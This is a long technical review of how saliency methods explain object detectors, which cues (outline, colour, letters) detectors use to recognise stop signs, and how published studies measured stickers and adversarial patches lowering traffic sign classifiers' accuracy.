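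Once it has a weight for every mask, D-RISE multiplies each mask by its weight and adds up the results. Areas that were visible when the detector still found the sign end up with high values. Because D-RISE multiplies the three factors, a proposal has to match in position, class and objectness to count. A second stop sign across the road adds nothing, because its box doesn't overlap the target's.

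However, the weight differs from the confidence score. Cosine similarity compares only the proportions of the class probabilities, so 0.06 and 0.03 would also give 0.89. If a mask lowers all the class probabilities by the same factor without changing the objectness, the confidence score can fall below the threshold while the D-RISE weight stays the same.

The class term also needs the full list of probabilities, which the standard software for YOLOv8 does not return. Andres and colleagues left the term out and multiplied only the box overlap by the score. With that formula, a box in the right place with the wrong class could still count as a match.

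Petsiuk and colleagues mostly used 5,000 masks, each made from a 16 by 16 grid with half the cells visible. Processing each image took about 70 seconds for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on an Nvidia Tesla V100, a data-centre processor of the time. The same set of masks can explain every detection in the image.

### A marker planted beside stop signs

Saliency maps are hard to check because nobody knows in advance which parts the detector uses. To make YOLOv3 depend on a known feature, Petsiuk and colleagues trained it on COCO images with added markers. They put a yellow circle at the top right corner of the box around every stop sign and a blue one at the top left of the box around every fire hydrant. On ordinary images, the detector's average precision for stop signs was 12.7% lower in relative terms, so it had evidently come to depend on the marker to some extent.

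They then put a yellow marker into a test photograph of a stop sign with a blue sign below it. The detector found the stop sign but also reported the blue sign as a stop sign. The D-RISE maps highlighted the marker for the false alarm but not for the real stop sign, which suggests that the detector could recognise the real one without the marker.

D-RISE also found the marker by averaging maps over many images. For each class, it crops the map around each detected object, resizes the crops to a common size and takes their mean. The average map for stop signs had a clear spot at the top right, where the marker had been during training. An octagon leaves the corners of its bounding box empty, so this spot was mostly beside the sign. A method limited to the sign's face could have missed it.

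The test shows that D-RISE can find a strong, compact cue, but a bright circle that always appears in the same place is probably easier to find than most of what a detector learns. A detector might rely on the slight difference between a straight edge and a curved one, which researchers can't plant as neatly.

Petsiuk and colleagues also made average maps for all 80 COCO classes, using the detectors trained on unaltered images. For people, the upper body stood out. For sinks, the area above the box stood out, because the tap is usually there and the labels don't include it. Stop signs should suit averaging, as they all have the same shape and usually stand upright. But the averages include only objects that the detector found, so if it misses most stop signs with a covered top, most of those signs will be missing from the average too.

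At 70 seconds each, the 40,000 images behind the YOLOv3 averages would take one processor about a month.

### Maps that look right without depending on the model

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It needs no training and has no information about what a sign is, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly similar to some saliency maps. This is a particular problem for road signs, because an edge detector run on a stop sign would mark the octagonal outline and the four letters, which most people would expect to matter. A saliency map could therefore look convincing but provide no evidence about the network.

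Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so the map should change. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a classifier until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

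Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, and their maps hardly changed even when the weights were random. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the values (whether a pixel counted for or against the class) no longer matched those in the original map.

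Yona and Greenfeld criticised these tests in 2021, arguing that the outcome depends on the images used. If an object fills the middle of every picture, even a random network's map may follow its shape. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) reports that Yona and Greenfeld repeated the test with images that combined several objects or parts of objects, and that Guided Backpropagation then passed.

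Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the randomisation tests on detectors and found that the result depended more on the detector than on the method. With EfficientDet-D0, the maps from all four gradient methods they tried changed clearly when they randomised the weights. With Faster R-CNN, the two methods based on Guided Backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern that remained after randomisation. They judged the maps by eye on only 15 images, so the ranking of the detectors is tentative. The results still suggest that anyone using gradient maps on a new YOLO version should repeat the test on it.

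D-RISE passed its own version of the weight test, as its maps became unintelligible when the detector's weights were randomised. The maps therefore don't just trace edges in the image, but a map can depend on the network and still highlight the wrong part of a sign.

### Masks create images that no camera would take

A grey patch on a stop sign removes part of the sign, but it also adds a grey shape with its own edges. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may label a balloon. Similarly, a mask that hides the corners of a red octagon could make it look like a round sign. The score may then drop because of the new shape rather than the loss of the corners.

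One response is to remove the highlighted pixels from the training images as well, then train a new network. If the pixels mattered, the new network should do badly. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reports that when Hooker and colleagues tried this, several saliency methods did little better than a random ranking of pixels. It adds that later work found a problem with filling the gaps with a fixed value, and that researchers now also use replacements that look more like real image content.

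Retraining produces a different network, though, so it may not show which parts the original depended on. A new network trained without the outline of a stop sign could learn to use the letters and do well, even if the original network had depended on the outline.

The objection to unrealistic images only partly applies to covered signs, because snow and stickers also produce images that are rare in training data, and the aim is to find out how the detector copes with such images. But a grey rectangle is a poor substitute for leaves, and the texture of an occluder can itself affect a network.

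### A sign can be smaller than one cell of the mask

On a 1280 by 720 photograph, each cell of a 16 by 16 grid is 80 pixels wide and 45 high. A motorway sign 50 pixels wide can fit almost entirely inside one cell, so most masks would hide or show nearly all of it. The map could show that the sign matters, but not whether the rim or the lettering matters more.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D-RISE and G-CAME on more than 8,000 tiny objects in COCO, each filling at most 0.5% of the image. The typical road sign described by Zhu and colleagues fills 0.2% of a street photograph, so it also counts as tiny. Only 0.9% of the total value in the D-RISE maps was inside the object's box, and D-RISE produced nearly identical maps for two neighbouring traffic lights. G-CAME put 26% inside the box, but its bell-shaped weight pushes the map towards the object regardless of what the detector used. The same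 weight could hide a real dependence on something farther away, such as the sign's pole.

A finer grid doesn't always help. It needs more masks, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that much smaller cells can stop the detector from finding anything. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested RISE with three grid sizes on classifiers for product defects. Its deletion test removes the highlighted pixels first and measures the area under the curve of the remaining score. A lower result is better, since removing important pixels should make the score fall early. For one small transformer, the result was 0.66 with an 8 by 8 grid, 0.99 with 16 by 16 and 0.91 with 32 by 32. The finer grids were tested on only 50 images, against 200 for the coarse one, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

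Andres and colleagues found that using a coarser grid for D-RISE can improve the result on one test and worsen it on another. Changing the grid from 16 by 16 to 4 by 4 improved the ordinary deletion result from 0.20 to 0.05. On a version of the test that counts only boxes in the right place, the same change made the result slightly worse, from 0.044 to 0.050.

Some methods divide the picture into segments of similar colour at several scales and hide whole segments instead of grid cells. *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection* (2023) introduced one such method, D-CLOSE, and reports smoother and more stable maps. On a stop sign, the segments might separate the white letters from the red background, which square cells can't do. With 500 masks, Andres and colleagues' own segment method, D-MFPP, gave cleaner maps than D-RISE, but with more masks D-RISE was slightly better on some measures.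 They tested only 18 images of the robot workspace and seven of a battery assembly table, so this is weak evidence for preferring either method.

### When one part can stand in for another

Saliency maps can also be misleading when a detector can recognise a sign from any one of several parts. In one new version of the invented sign, either half is enough for a score of 0.9. In another, the detector needs both halves and otherwise gives 0.

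| | Either half is enough | Both halves are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when a patch covers one half | 0 | 0.9 |
| Random masks: average with that half visible | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Random masks: average with that half hidden | 0.45 | 0 |
| Difference between the averages | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The sliding patch makes each half of the first sign look irrelevant, although the detector fails when both are hidden. Random masking shows that the halves matter, but it gives a difference of 0.45 for both signs, so the two maps would look the same after the usual rescaling. Yet a branch over the top half would leave the first sign's score unchanged and make the detector miss the second sign.

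This gets worse when more parts can substitute for one another. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.9 whenever it sees at least one of a stop sign's eight corners. If the masks leave half of the corners visible on average, hiding any one corner lowers the average score by just 0.007, because at least one other corner is almost always visible. Every corner therefore looks unimportant. If the masks leave only 10% of the corners visible, hiding one lowers the average score by 0.43. The map therefore depends on how much the masks hide, and one made with light masking may be a poor guide to heavily covered signs.

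For a single sign, researchers could avoid the problem by directly testing every combination of covered and visible parts. A sign divided into eight parts has 256 combinations, which would take about four seconds to test at the speed Petsiuk and colleagues reported for YOLOv3. Researchers could then check whether a region is critical by covering it and comparing the drop in score with the drop from covering equal areas elsewhere on the sign.

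### Newer methods and how to compare them

Interest in explaining detectors has grown quickly. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (*Explaining What Machines See*, 2025) counted about 89 search results a month for "explainable AI" together with "object detection" in 2022, and 376 a month in early 2025. Much of the newer work focuses on speed.

*EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) reads the map directly from a detection transformer, without extra runs of the detector. Such a detector has internal "queries", each of which can become one detected object. Each query gives weights to different places in the image when it gathers information. EIVE finds the query for the object, follows it through the layers and merges its weights into one map. The table shows the paper's results for Deformable DETR on COCO, where D-RISE used 2,000 masks. VPS is another method that covers parts of the image. Insertion reverses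 deletion by adding the highlighted pixels first, so a higher value is better. The pointing game is the share of maps whose highest point lies on the object.

| Method | Seconds per object | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| ODAM (gradients) | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| D-RISE | 42 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
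| VPS | 111 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| EIVE | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

EIVE is more than 500 times as fast as D-RISE and clearly better at insertion. On deletion, the last four methods are almost equal, with VPS slightly ahead despite having the second-lowest pointing score. The pointing game evidently doesn't measure which pixels the detector needs. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains that a correct map will score badly on such a test if the model really uses the object's surroundings. The pointing game is even less useful for finding critical regions, because a peak anywhere on the stop sign counts as a hit, whether on the rim or on the letter O.

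Comparisons can also mislead if they test an unsuitable version of a model. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) objects that the original ODAM experiments used a demonstration version of DETR, the first detection transformer, instead of the standard one. It also argues that ODAM's maps for box position are incorrect. Xiang and colleagues used standard trained detectors, so at least the first objection doesn't apply to their table.

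Researchers also disagree about what a saliency map is for. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that most tests address why a model chose a class but neglect why it chose that class over another. On a 30 km/h sign, the red ring may explain most of the score for "speed limit 30". An ordinary map could therefore show the first digit as a minor detail, even though a classifier needs it to rule out 80.

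Xiang and colleagues tested only objects that the detector had found correctly, with a confidence score and an IoU above 0.5. For covered signs, the misses are at least as interesting. D-RISE can make maps for those too, because a person can supply the box and class that the detector should have found. When Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a backpack that the detector had missed, the map highlighted its straps, so the detector had apparently picked up some useful evidence. If a map for a missed stop sign highlighted the visible letters, the detector would have picked up evidence from them that was too weak to pass the threshold. A map with no clear peak would suggest that the detector had found nothing useful in the visible part.

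## Does a detector know a stop sign by its outline, its colour or its letters?

A detector could recognise a stop sign by its octagonal outline, its red face or its four white letters. In 2023, Riya and colleagues altered stop signs in several ways and tested them on a YOLOv7 detector they had trained on European street scenes. They concluded that shape is a core feature for the detector. They also covered stop signs with snow-like patches and found that the position of the snow matters.

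### Snow at the top and snow at the bottom

The detector's confidence score fell as the patches covered more of a stop sign. When snow hid the upper part of the octagon, the detector missed the sign even when relatively little of it was covered. The same amount of snow at the bottom did not make the detector miss it.

This would make the top of the stop sign a critical region, but the evidence is weak. Riya and colleagues show the snow results only as a graph. They don't state how many signs they covered or which confidence threshold they used, so the sudden failure could be a small drop in score that crossed the threshold. Even if they covered all nine stop signs in their test set, a few unusual photographs could explain the difference between covering the top and covering the bottom.

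The outline alone can't easily explain the result either. An octagon looks the same upside down, so snow over the top fifth hides as much of the sign's face as snow over the bottom fifth, and each hides 30% of the outline. If detection depended only on how much of the octagon was visible, both should impair it equally.

The background may explain the difference. Signs often stand against a pale sky, so snow along the top may blend into it and hide the edge, while snow at the bottom stands out against darker houses or hedges. Repeating the test with brown leaves, which are easy to see against the sky, would check this. Poles and smaller signs may also interrupt the lower rim in many training photographs, which would make the upper rim the more reliable cue.

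### Green paint and the letters KFC

The detector gave confidence scores above 80% to a green octagon with the word "STOP" on it and to red octagons with "KFC" in place of "STOP". The only cue these signs all share is the octagonal outline, so it looks like the obvious explanation for the scores.

But each altered sign still had two of the three cues of an ordinary stop sign. A detector that accepts anything with at least two of them would accept the green sign and the KFC signs, even though it gives the outline no more weight than the colour or the word. A red disc with the word STOP would be a better test, because a detector that requires the octagon would miss it and a detector that requires any two cues would find it.

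Two options for each cue (octagon or disc, red or green, STOP or KFC) give eight possible signs. Riya and colleagues report results for three of them, all octagons, including the ordinary stop sign. They also planned to test round stop signs, and they write that changing the shape seemed to affect stop signs and speed limit signs, but they give no score for a round stop sign.

Colour clearly had some effect. In tests that varied the background colour of the signs, the scores for stop signs and speed limits dropped most as the amount of red approached zero. Traffic lights kept high scores in various colours, probably because the training images showed them in different colours.

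The surroundings seem to matter less. The detector also found traffic signs printed on people's clothing, with high confidence, so it doesn't need to see a pole or a roadside. It began to miss stop signs only when they were turned more than 70 degrees away from the camera. At that angle a sign looks about a third as wide as it is tall, so if the detector uses the outline, it must also recognise very narrow octagons.

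There is less evidence about the letters. In a student exercise, *Attacks on YOLOv3 Object Detection Model for Detecting Stop Signs*, YOLOv3 still detected a stop sign with stripes over its letters when the sign faced the camera. Detectors also found stop signs with stickers on them in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Both results are consistent with a detector that needs the octagon, but also with one that needs any two of outline, colour and letters.

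In *MobilBye* (2019), researchers projected speed limit signs in the wrong colours, including black and white, in front of a commercial driver-assistance camera, the Mobileye 630 PRO. The camera accepted all of them, and the researchers concluded that it relies only on shape. But colour doesn't help distinguish a limit of 30 from one of 80, so a system for reading speed limits gains little from using it. The result may therefore not apply to stop sign detectors, which might use colour.

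### The cues depend on the other classes

The detector that Riya and colleagues trained had only four classes: stop signs, speed limits, pedestrian crossings and traffic lights. The stop sign was the only octagon among them, and presumably the only sign with a mostly red face or a large word on it. Its outline, colour or lettering alone would therefore separate it from the other classes, so the training did little to make the detector learn all three.

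This also makes the KFC result less surprising. The detector could only classify a red octagon as a stop sign, as one of three things that look nothing like it, or as background. If it had trained on red octagonal advertisements labelled as a separate class, it would have needed the lettering to tell them apart from stop signs.

The table shows which cues separate a stop sign from some other things a car might pass.

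| Object | Octagonal outline | Red face | Word STOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round speed limit sign, white with a red ring | Separates | Separates | Separates |
| Round no-entry sign, red with a white bar | Separates | Doesn't separate | Separates |
| Red awning | Separates | Doesn't separate | Separates |
| Red octagonal advertisement | Doesn't separate | Doesn't separate | Separates |

If a set of training images contains 100 stop signs and only five other red objects of similar size, a detector that reports every red object of that size as a stop sign would be right 95% of the time. Adding 200 no-entry signs would lower that to 33%, and the detector would have to learn a different rule.

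The most useful cue for recognising an object depends on what it must be distinguished from. For example, *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (2022) describes distinguishing a zebra from a horse as a texture task, and distinguishing a zebra from a car with zebra stripes as a shape task.

Common American signs can often be told apart by their outlines. *Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning* (2020) lists an octagon for stop signs, a downward triangle for yield signs and a rectangle for speed limits. But telling an octagon from a disc requires a fairly large image. An octagon's corners stick out beyond the largest circle that fits inside it by only 8% of the circle's radius. That is about two pixels on a sign 50 pixels wide, and less than one on a sign 20 pixels wide. A detector may therefore need the white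 bar or the lettering to distinguish a distant no-entry sign from a stop sign, even if the outline is enough up close.

Riya and colleagues acknowledge that they used only four classes and call for tests of whether similarly shaped signs confuse the detector. Until someone does those tests, the results are best read as showing which cues were enough for this detector to recognise these four classes.

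### A cat with elephant skin

Research on shape in neural networks began mostly with classifiers, and with objects that have much more surface pattern than a road sign. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed 1,280 of these images to people and to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

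Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and between 17% and 43% for the other three networks. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture was no longer a useful cue, 81% of its answers matched the shape. The preference for texture evidently came from the training images as well as the design of the network.

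They also used these networks as the first stage of a Faster R-CNN detector. The detector reached an mAP of 70.7 with the network trained on ordinary photographs, and 75.1 with one trained on both ordinary and repainted photographs and then further on ordinary ones. They attribute the improvement to better use of shape, but the network trained only on repainted photographs strongly preferred shape and reached only 70.6. The greater variety of training images may explain the gain just as well.

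In *Trapped in texture bias?*, Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested 68 models for detecting objects or tracing their outlines on COCO photographs whose objects had been given the textures of paintings. In one version, they repainted only the area inside each object, so its outline stayed visible. Some types of model handled the changed textures significantly better than others, while training schedules and pre-training made only a minor difference.

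It is not obvious how a preference for texture would affect the recognition of a stop sign. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region with the same visual statistics throughout, like fur or a wall of bottles. The flat paint of a stop sign has almost no texture, and its letters are small shapes. But an occluder may have plenty of texture. If a bush hides half of a sign, a network that depends on texture may have strong evidence for a plant and little for a sign.

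Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) also question the test itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the added texture filled the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more texture to use. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines of the objects, which may have nudged them towards answering by shape.

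Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the mixed images are hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose from all their usual categories, they named the shape correctly in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. Shape preference is a ratio between the two, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues made clearer images that show the two cues separately, and scored how high each network ranked the right answer. For ResNet-50, this gave a texture preference of 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the older images.

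### Removing one cue at a time

A detector that prefers one cue when two conflict may still rely on both. For example, it might follow the outline whenever a sign's outline and colour disagree, but still miss an ordinary sign whose colour has faded. Reliance matters more for covered signs, because a branch hides cues without replacing them with those of another sign.

Burgert and colleagues measured how much a classifier relies on a cue by weakening that cue in photographs and recording how much accuracy the classifier kept. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. To disrupt local shape, they used a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of an object. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps most edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. The table gives the share of their original accuracy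 that people and some of the 12 networks kept. CLIP is a transformer trained on images with captions.

| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

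Shuffling small tiles reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy far more than the other changes did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the model relied mainly on local shape, and that the earlier experiments may have mistaken this for a preference for texture. Better training more than doubled the accuracy that the same architecture kept after shuffling. However, shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet, and smaller tiles create more of them, so these edges may have caused some of the loss.

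Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) raise another objection in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. Shuffling tiles may destroy more useful information than smoothing a surface does. If so, a larger drop in accuracy after shuffling doesn't show greater reliance on shape. To compare the two changes fairly, they use a fixed set of image features that is independent of the networks being tested, and measure how well those features separate the categories before and after each change.

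They calculate separability as the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. If separability is 2.0 for the original images and 1.2 for blurred ones, the loss is 1 − 1.2/2.0 = 0.4. They can then compare this blur with a shape distortion that also has a loss of 0.4. At similar losses, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy when blur weakened the texture than when warping distorted the shape. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

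Besides the matching, the two studies differ in how they altered the images. Jiang and colleagues warped the images smoothly instead of shuffling tiles, so edges bent but didn't break. They also used an ordinary blur, which weakens edges along with texture. By their measure of how well edges and other brightness changes are preserved, the blurred images kept only 57% of the original value, compared with 86% for the smoothing filter that Burgert and colleagues used. Some of the apparent reliance on texture could therefore be reliance on sharp local edges, which would fit both sets of results.

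In both studies, removing colour had only a small effect on most networks. But stop signs are almost always red, while ordinary objects such as cars and chairs come in many colours. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of images, the features it relied on varied with the task. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical datasets, and smoothing the texture reduced performance more on aerial and satellite images than on ordinary photographs. A network trained on road signs may well depend on colour more than one trained on ImageNet.

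### Corners without an octagon

A network can use the edges of an octagon without representing the octagon as a whole. It might use a short straight edge between red and background, or a corner where two such edges meet at 135 degrees. To represent the whole outline, it must also encode how all eight corners are arranged. A network that only counts corners could give the same score to a stop sign and to a jumble of its pieces.

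Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested whether the classifier VGG-19 needs an object's overall shape to recognise it. They took six black silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, and rearranged their parts. VGG-19 still listed the right object among its five most likely answers for five of the six. People who saw the rearranged silhouettes for one second recognised 23% of them.

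They then gave the same six objects saw-toothed edges but kept their overall shape. People recognised 92% of these at the same viewing time, while VGG-19's top five answers never included the right one. Similarly, when VGG-19 was shown the silhouette of a bear with straightened edges, its answers included a warplane, a stretcher and a couch, which all have straight edges but look nothing like a bear.

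Six silhouettes and one old classifier are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, but the saw-toothed edges are relevant to covered signs. Snow and leaves along the rim of a stop sign can leave a ragged edge that a driver hardly notices, because the octagon is still obvious. A network that depends on short straight edges could have serious trouble recognising the sign, even if only a small fraction of it is covered.

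*Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) reports a similar test on a detector. The researchers swapped patches inside each object three times, until its shape was barely recognisable. In most categories, the detector still made the same prediction with similar confidence. This suggests that detectors can also recognise objects from local parts that are out of place, though swapping a few patches leaves some of the original arrangement intact.

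Models can make good use of the whole shape. *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) found that convolutional networks encode shape information in their last few layers, even though their final answers tend to follow texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 models on pairs of images made from the same 16 tiles, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model has to use the arrangement of the tiles to get both right.

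One transformer trained on ordinary labels got both images right in 24% of the pairs. Another, trained to match images with text, got both right in 78%, although the two had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. Training on repainted photographs had little or no effect on this score, although it had greatly increased the preference for shape in the earlier work. A model can therefore favour shape over texture and still make little use of how the parts fit together.

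### How to separate edges from outline on a sign

Some of these tests can't be applied directly to a stop sign. *MindSet* (2024) describes "Frankenstein" silhouettes, in which one half of an object is replaced by its mirror image. People found them much harder to recognise than whole silhouettes, while networks did about equally well on both. But Doshi and colleagues point out that flipping half of a symmetric shape changes nothing, so a stop sign's octagon would look the same afterwards.

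A better test would start with a plain red octagon, without letters or a border, cut into quarters that are moved slightly apart to leave a narrow cross of background. The comparison image would swap diagonally opposite quarters without rotating them, so that the slanted edges and their corners face the centre and the outer outline is a square. Both images would have the same amount of red and the same gaps, so only the arrangement of the pieces would differ. A third image would keep the octagon whole but give it a finely toothed edge.

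| Image | Detector that uses local edges | Detector that uses the whole outline |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters in their normal places | Finds it | Finds it |
| Quarters swapped | Finds it | Misses it |
| Octagon with a toothed edge | Misses it | Finds it |

The test also needs a red square cut into four pieces. If the detector also labels that a stop sign, it may be relying on colour alone, and the other images show little about shape. Training the detector on no-entry signs as a separate class would make that error less likely. The signs must also be large enough in the image for the teeth to be visible. An octagon 50 pixels wide has sides about 21 pixels long, which is enough, but on a sign 15 pixels wide the teeth would blur.

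Testing the letters needs a different approach, because covering them also hides other parts of the sign. The letters on a stop sign take up roughly the middle third of its height, so a band that covers them hides 40% of the face and 20% of the outline. Painting over the letters in the sign's own red would remove them without hiding any of the outline or adding an occluder. Researchers could also rearrange the letters to spell POTS to find out whether the detector uses the word or just white shapes on red.

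## Why does a small sticker defeat some signs and not others?

Stickers that hide about a fifth of a 30 km/h sign can make a classifier misread almost every image of it, while similar stickers may have no effect on a stop sign. A sticker's position matters as much as its size. Vandals usually aren't trying to fool a classifier, so the average effect of randomly placed stickers is the best guide to everyday harm. Stickers in the worst possible position are rarer but can do far more harm.

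### Eleven classifiers and five signs

Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues from Volkswagen and the Technical University of Munich measured both kinds of harm in 2022 in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*. They trained 11 convolutional networks on GTSRB, a German dataset with 43 types of sign: two VGG networks, InceptionV3 and eight networks from the ResNet family. The paper sometimes calls the networks detectors, but all 11 are classifiers.

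The researchers pasted pictures of ordinary stickers onto images of five signs: 30 km/h, yield, stop, no entry and children crossing. They adjusted each sticker's brightness, contrast and blur to match the photograph. They placed some stickers at random and others at the peaks of a gradient saliency map. For the rest, a program searched for the layout that most increased a network's error. The program tested each layout on many images, so it found a layout that was bad for a type of sign rather than the worst one for each photograph.

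Their coverage measure, *C*, is the IoU of the stickers and the sign (the area they share divided by the total area they cover). If the stickers lie entirely on the sign, *C* equals the covered fraction. If they hang over the edge, *C* is slightly lower. For example, if a sign has an area of 100 and 4 of the stickers' 20 units of area hang over the edge, the covered fraction is 16% and *C* is 16/104, or 15%. The measure would be a poor choice for branches, because a bush that hides a whole sign and takes up five times the sign's area in the image has a *C* of only 20%.

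Up to five randomly placed stickers, or about 20% coverage, caused no significant drop in accuracy on any of the five signs. With layouts found by search, the 30 km/h sign was the most sensitive and the stop sign the most robust. Two or three stickers were enough to bring accuracy on the children crossing sign close to zero. The saliency layouts covered about as much of the signs as the searched ones but did less damage, so the peaks of a gradient map don't always show which parts of a sign matter most.

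Randomly placed stickers have little effect because they rarely hide all of an important part of the sign. If they cover 20% of a sign's face, they cover about 20% of the digit 3 on average, and the rest of the digit is usually still legible. If the digit takes up 10% of the face, half as much sticker area would hide it completely when placed directly over it.

Rare failures can have little effect on an average, though. Bayzidi and colleagues repeated each random experiment 100 times. If the layouts in three of those runs had hidden the digit and made a network misread every image, its average accuracy would have dropped by only three points.

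### The same stickers on real signs

The researchers then put stickers on real signs and filmed them with a phone on a car's dashboard, starting from 50 metres away. They tested three networks on the children crossing sign and two on each of the others. Besides the layouts of ordinary stickers found by search, they tried two older attacks that use computer-designed patterns. Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) puts its pattern on parts of the sign where the network seems vulnerable. Adversarial Patch uses a conspicuous pattern that is supposed to work anywhere. The table shows the networks' accuracy on the video frames, and the last row gives each method's average coverage.

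| Sign | Uncovered | Ordinary stickers, searched layout | RP2 | Adversarial Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 97.85% | 0.71% | 29.22% | 100% |
| Yield | 100% | 2.59% | 67.12% | 99.37% |
| Stop | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No entry | 99.64% | 5.15% | 71.95% | 100% |
| Children crossing | 100% | 0.7% | 1.13% | 99.37% |
| Coverage (*C*) | none | 18% | 20% | 24% |

These stickers are small only relative to the sign. On a stop sign 76 cm tall, 18% of the face is about 860 square centimetres, or 1.4 sheets of A4 paper.

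Stop signs were harder to defeat than the other signs, but their perfect score applies only to the two networks in that test. In the tests on edited images, the searched layouts reduced ResNet18's average accuracy over the five signs to 8.55%. If all five signs count equally in that average, its accuracy on stop signs was at most 43%, and it could only be that high if it misread every image of the other four.

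### One digit or a whole octagon

Bayzidi and colleagues attribute the differences to the location of each sign's distinguishing features. A 30 km/h sign has the same shape, border and second digit as a 20 or an 80, so a network can tell them apart only by the first digit. For the children crossing sign, the network depends on the picture in the middle of the triangle, because GTSRB contains several other triangular signs with the same border.

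The stop sign is the only octagon in the dataset and the only sign with the word STOP. Its features are also spread out. A band that hides all four letters covers 40% of the face, so stickers covering 18% of the face can't hide the whole band, let alone the outline. The searches for different networks did not converge on any one feature of the stop sign.

The results for the other two signs don't fit this explanation as well. Accuracy fell to 2.59% on yield and 5.15% on no entry, even though both should be easy to distinguish from the other signs. Yield is the only triangle in GTSRB that points down, and no entry is the only red disc with a white bar.

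The stop sign may be easier to recognise under stickers because it has more cues. If stickers disrupt part of its outline, a network can still use the red face and the letters, while a yield sign has only its outline and border. Stickers may instead add misleading features. The middle of a yield sign is blank, while warning triangles have a black symbol there, so a network might mistake a sticker for a symbol. If the networks mostly misclassified the covered yield signs as warning triangles, they probably mistook the stickers for symbols.

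### Do different networks depend on the same parts?

Bayzidi and colleagues tested whether networks share critical regions by applying each network's worst sticker layouts to all 11 networks. Averaged over the five signs, accuracy was 22% with layouts found for the same network and 40% with layouts found for another network. Both are far below the networks' accuracy with random stickers, so the critical regions must overlap considerably.

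Some networks' layouts worked better against other networks than others did. Layouts found for ResNet18 reduced the other ten networks to an average accuracy of 32%, while layouts found for InceptionV3 left the others at 57%. Layouts found for other networks reduced InceptionV3's own accuracy to 33%, so it was not especially resistant. It apparently shared the other networks' weaknesses and also had some of its own, which the layouts found for it exploited.

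Some of this overlap comes from the signs themselves, since every network needs the first digit to identify a speed limit. The published averages combine all five signs, so the overlap could be almost complete for the 30 km/h sign and slight for the stop sign. All 11 networks were also convolutional and trained on the same images, which may have added to the overlap.

Bayzidi and colleagues suggest using shared critical regions to check a system's readings. If a system reports a 30 km/h sign, for example, it could check that a 3 is visible. This would catch some wrong readings of covered signs, but it would not recover the correct reading.

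### How far apart are average and worst-case harm?

Suppose a sticker causes an error at only 2% of the possible positions on a sign. A sticker placed at random will rarely cause an error, but a program that tries 100 random positions has an 87% chance of finding at least one that does. A network can therefore seem robust when tested with randomly placed stickers, even though a search would probably find a position that causes an error.

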